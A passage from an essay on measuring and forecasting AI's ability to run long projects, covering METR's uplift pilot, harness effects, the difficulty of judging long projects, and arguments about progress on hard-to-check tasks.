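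People also help in ways that are missing from headlines. The article that Epoch's writer asked for came with about 40 comments, and the compiler needed Carlini's intervention. Companies have reasons to keep such details private. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

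When a person and a model succeed together, it takes an experiment to tell how much each contributed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because both groups had the same task, the newer model accounts for the difference. To measure how much the people contributed, METR would need to compare both groups with agents working alone.

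The harness may also contribute to the results. METR tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two popular coding tools, and found no significant difference from its own simpler harness. But the harness made a large difference on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so forecasters have to specify whether an AI running a project may use custom software.

Judging a long project can also take longer than a forecast allows. If an AI finishes a payroll system in December and every employee gets the right amount, a judge could call the project a success. But the tax rules may change in April, and the company may then find that nobody, person or AI, can safely modify the code. A forecaster who needs an answer by the end of the year has to accept the December verdict, because the better answer would come too late to help with the next forecast.

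### Is the gap one of ability?

Some forecasters think AI is better at managing work than these results suggest. They think testers measure what is easy to check, companies are slow to reorganize, and few people have tried hard to make AI run a whole project. Yegge blames separate departments, hiring freezes and a lack of trust between senior and junior engineers. Cotra looked for an AI that had planned a child's birthday party and didn't find one, which supports this view a little, because perhaps nobody had thought it worth the effort.

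Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, but denies that it is improving slowly there. He argues that being easy to check is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on vaguer tasks and just take longer. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He thinks four more years of existing trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks.

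OpenAI's figures and METR's grades for evaluation design both fit Todd's account fairly well. In OpenAI's figures, success on real tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. But research taste is one of Todd's slower cases, and the part of orchestration that OpenAI's staff still handle themselves. If it improves more slowly than programming, AI may be able to build almost anything a person specifies some years before it can be trusted to choose the project.

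Companies could test the deployment explanation. They could keep one model fixed for six months while a team improved its tools, instructions and access to company files, and give it the same kinds of project at the start and end. If its success rate on day-long tasks rose from 35% to 70%, most of the gap would have come from how people used it. METR's pilot instead changed the model and kept the task fixed, and the 1.8-fold gain suggests that ability still accounts for a good part of the difference. OpenAI's agents got new models and, presumably, better tools in the same seven months, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from each.
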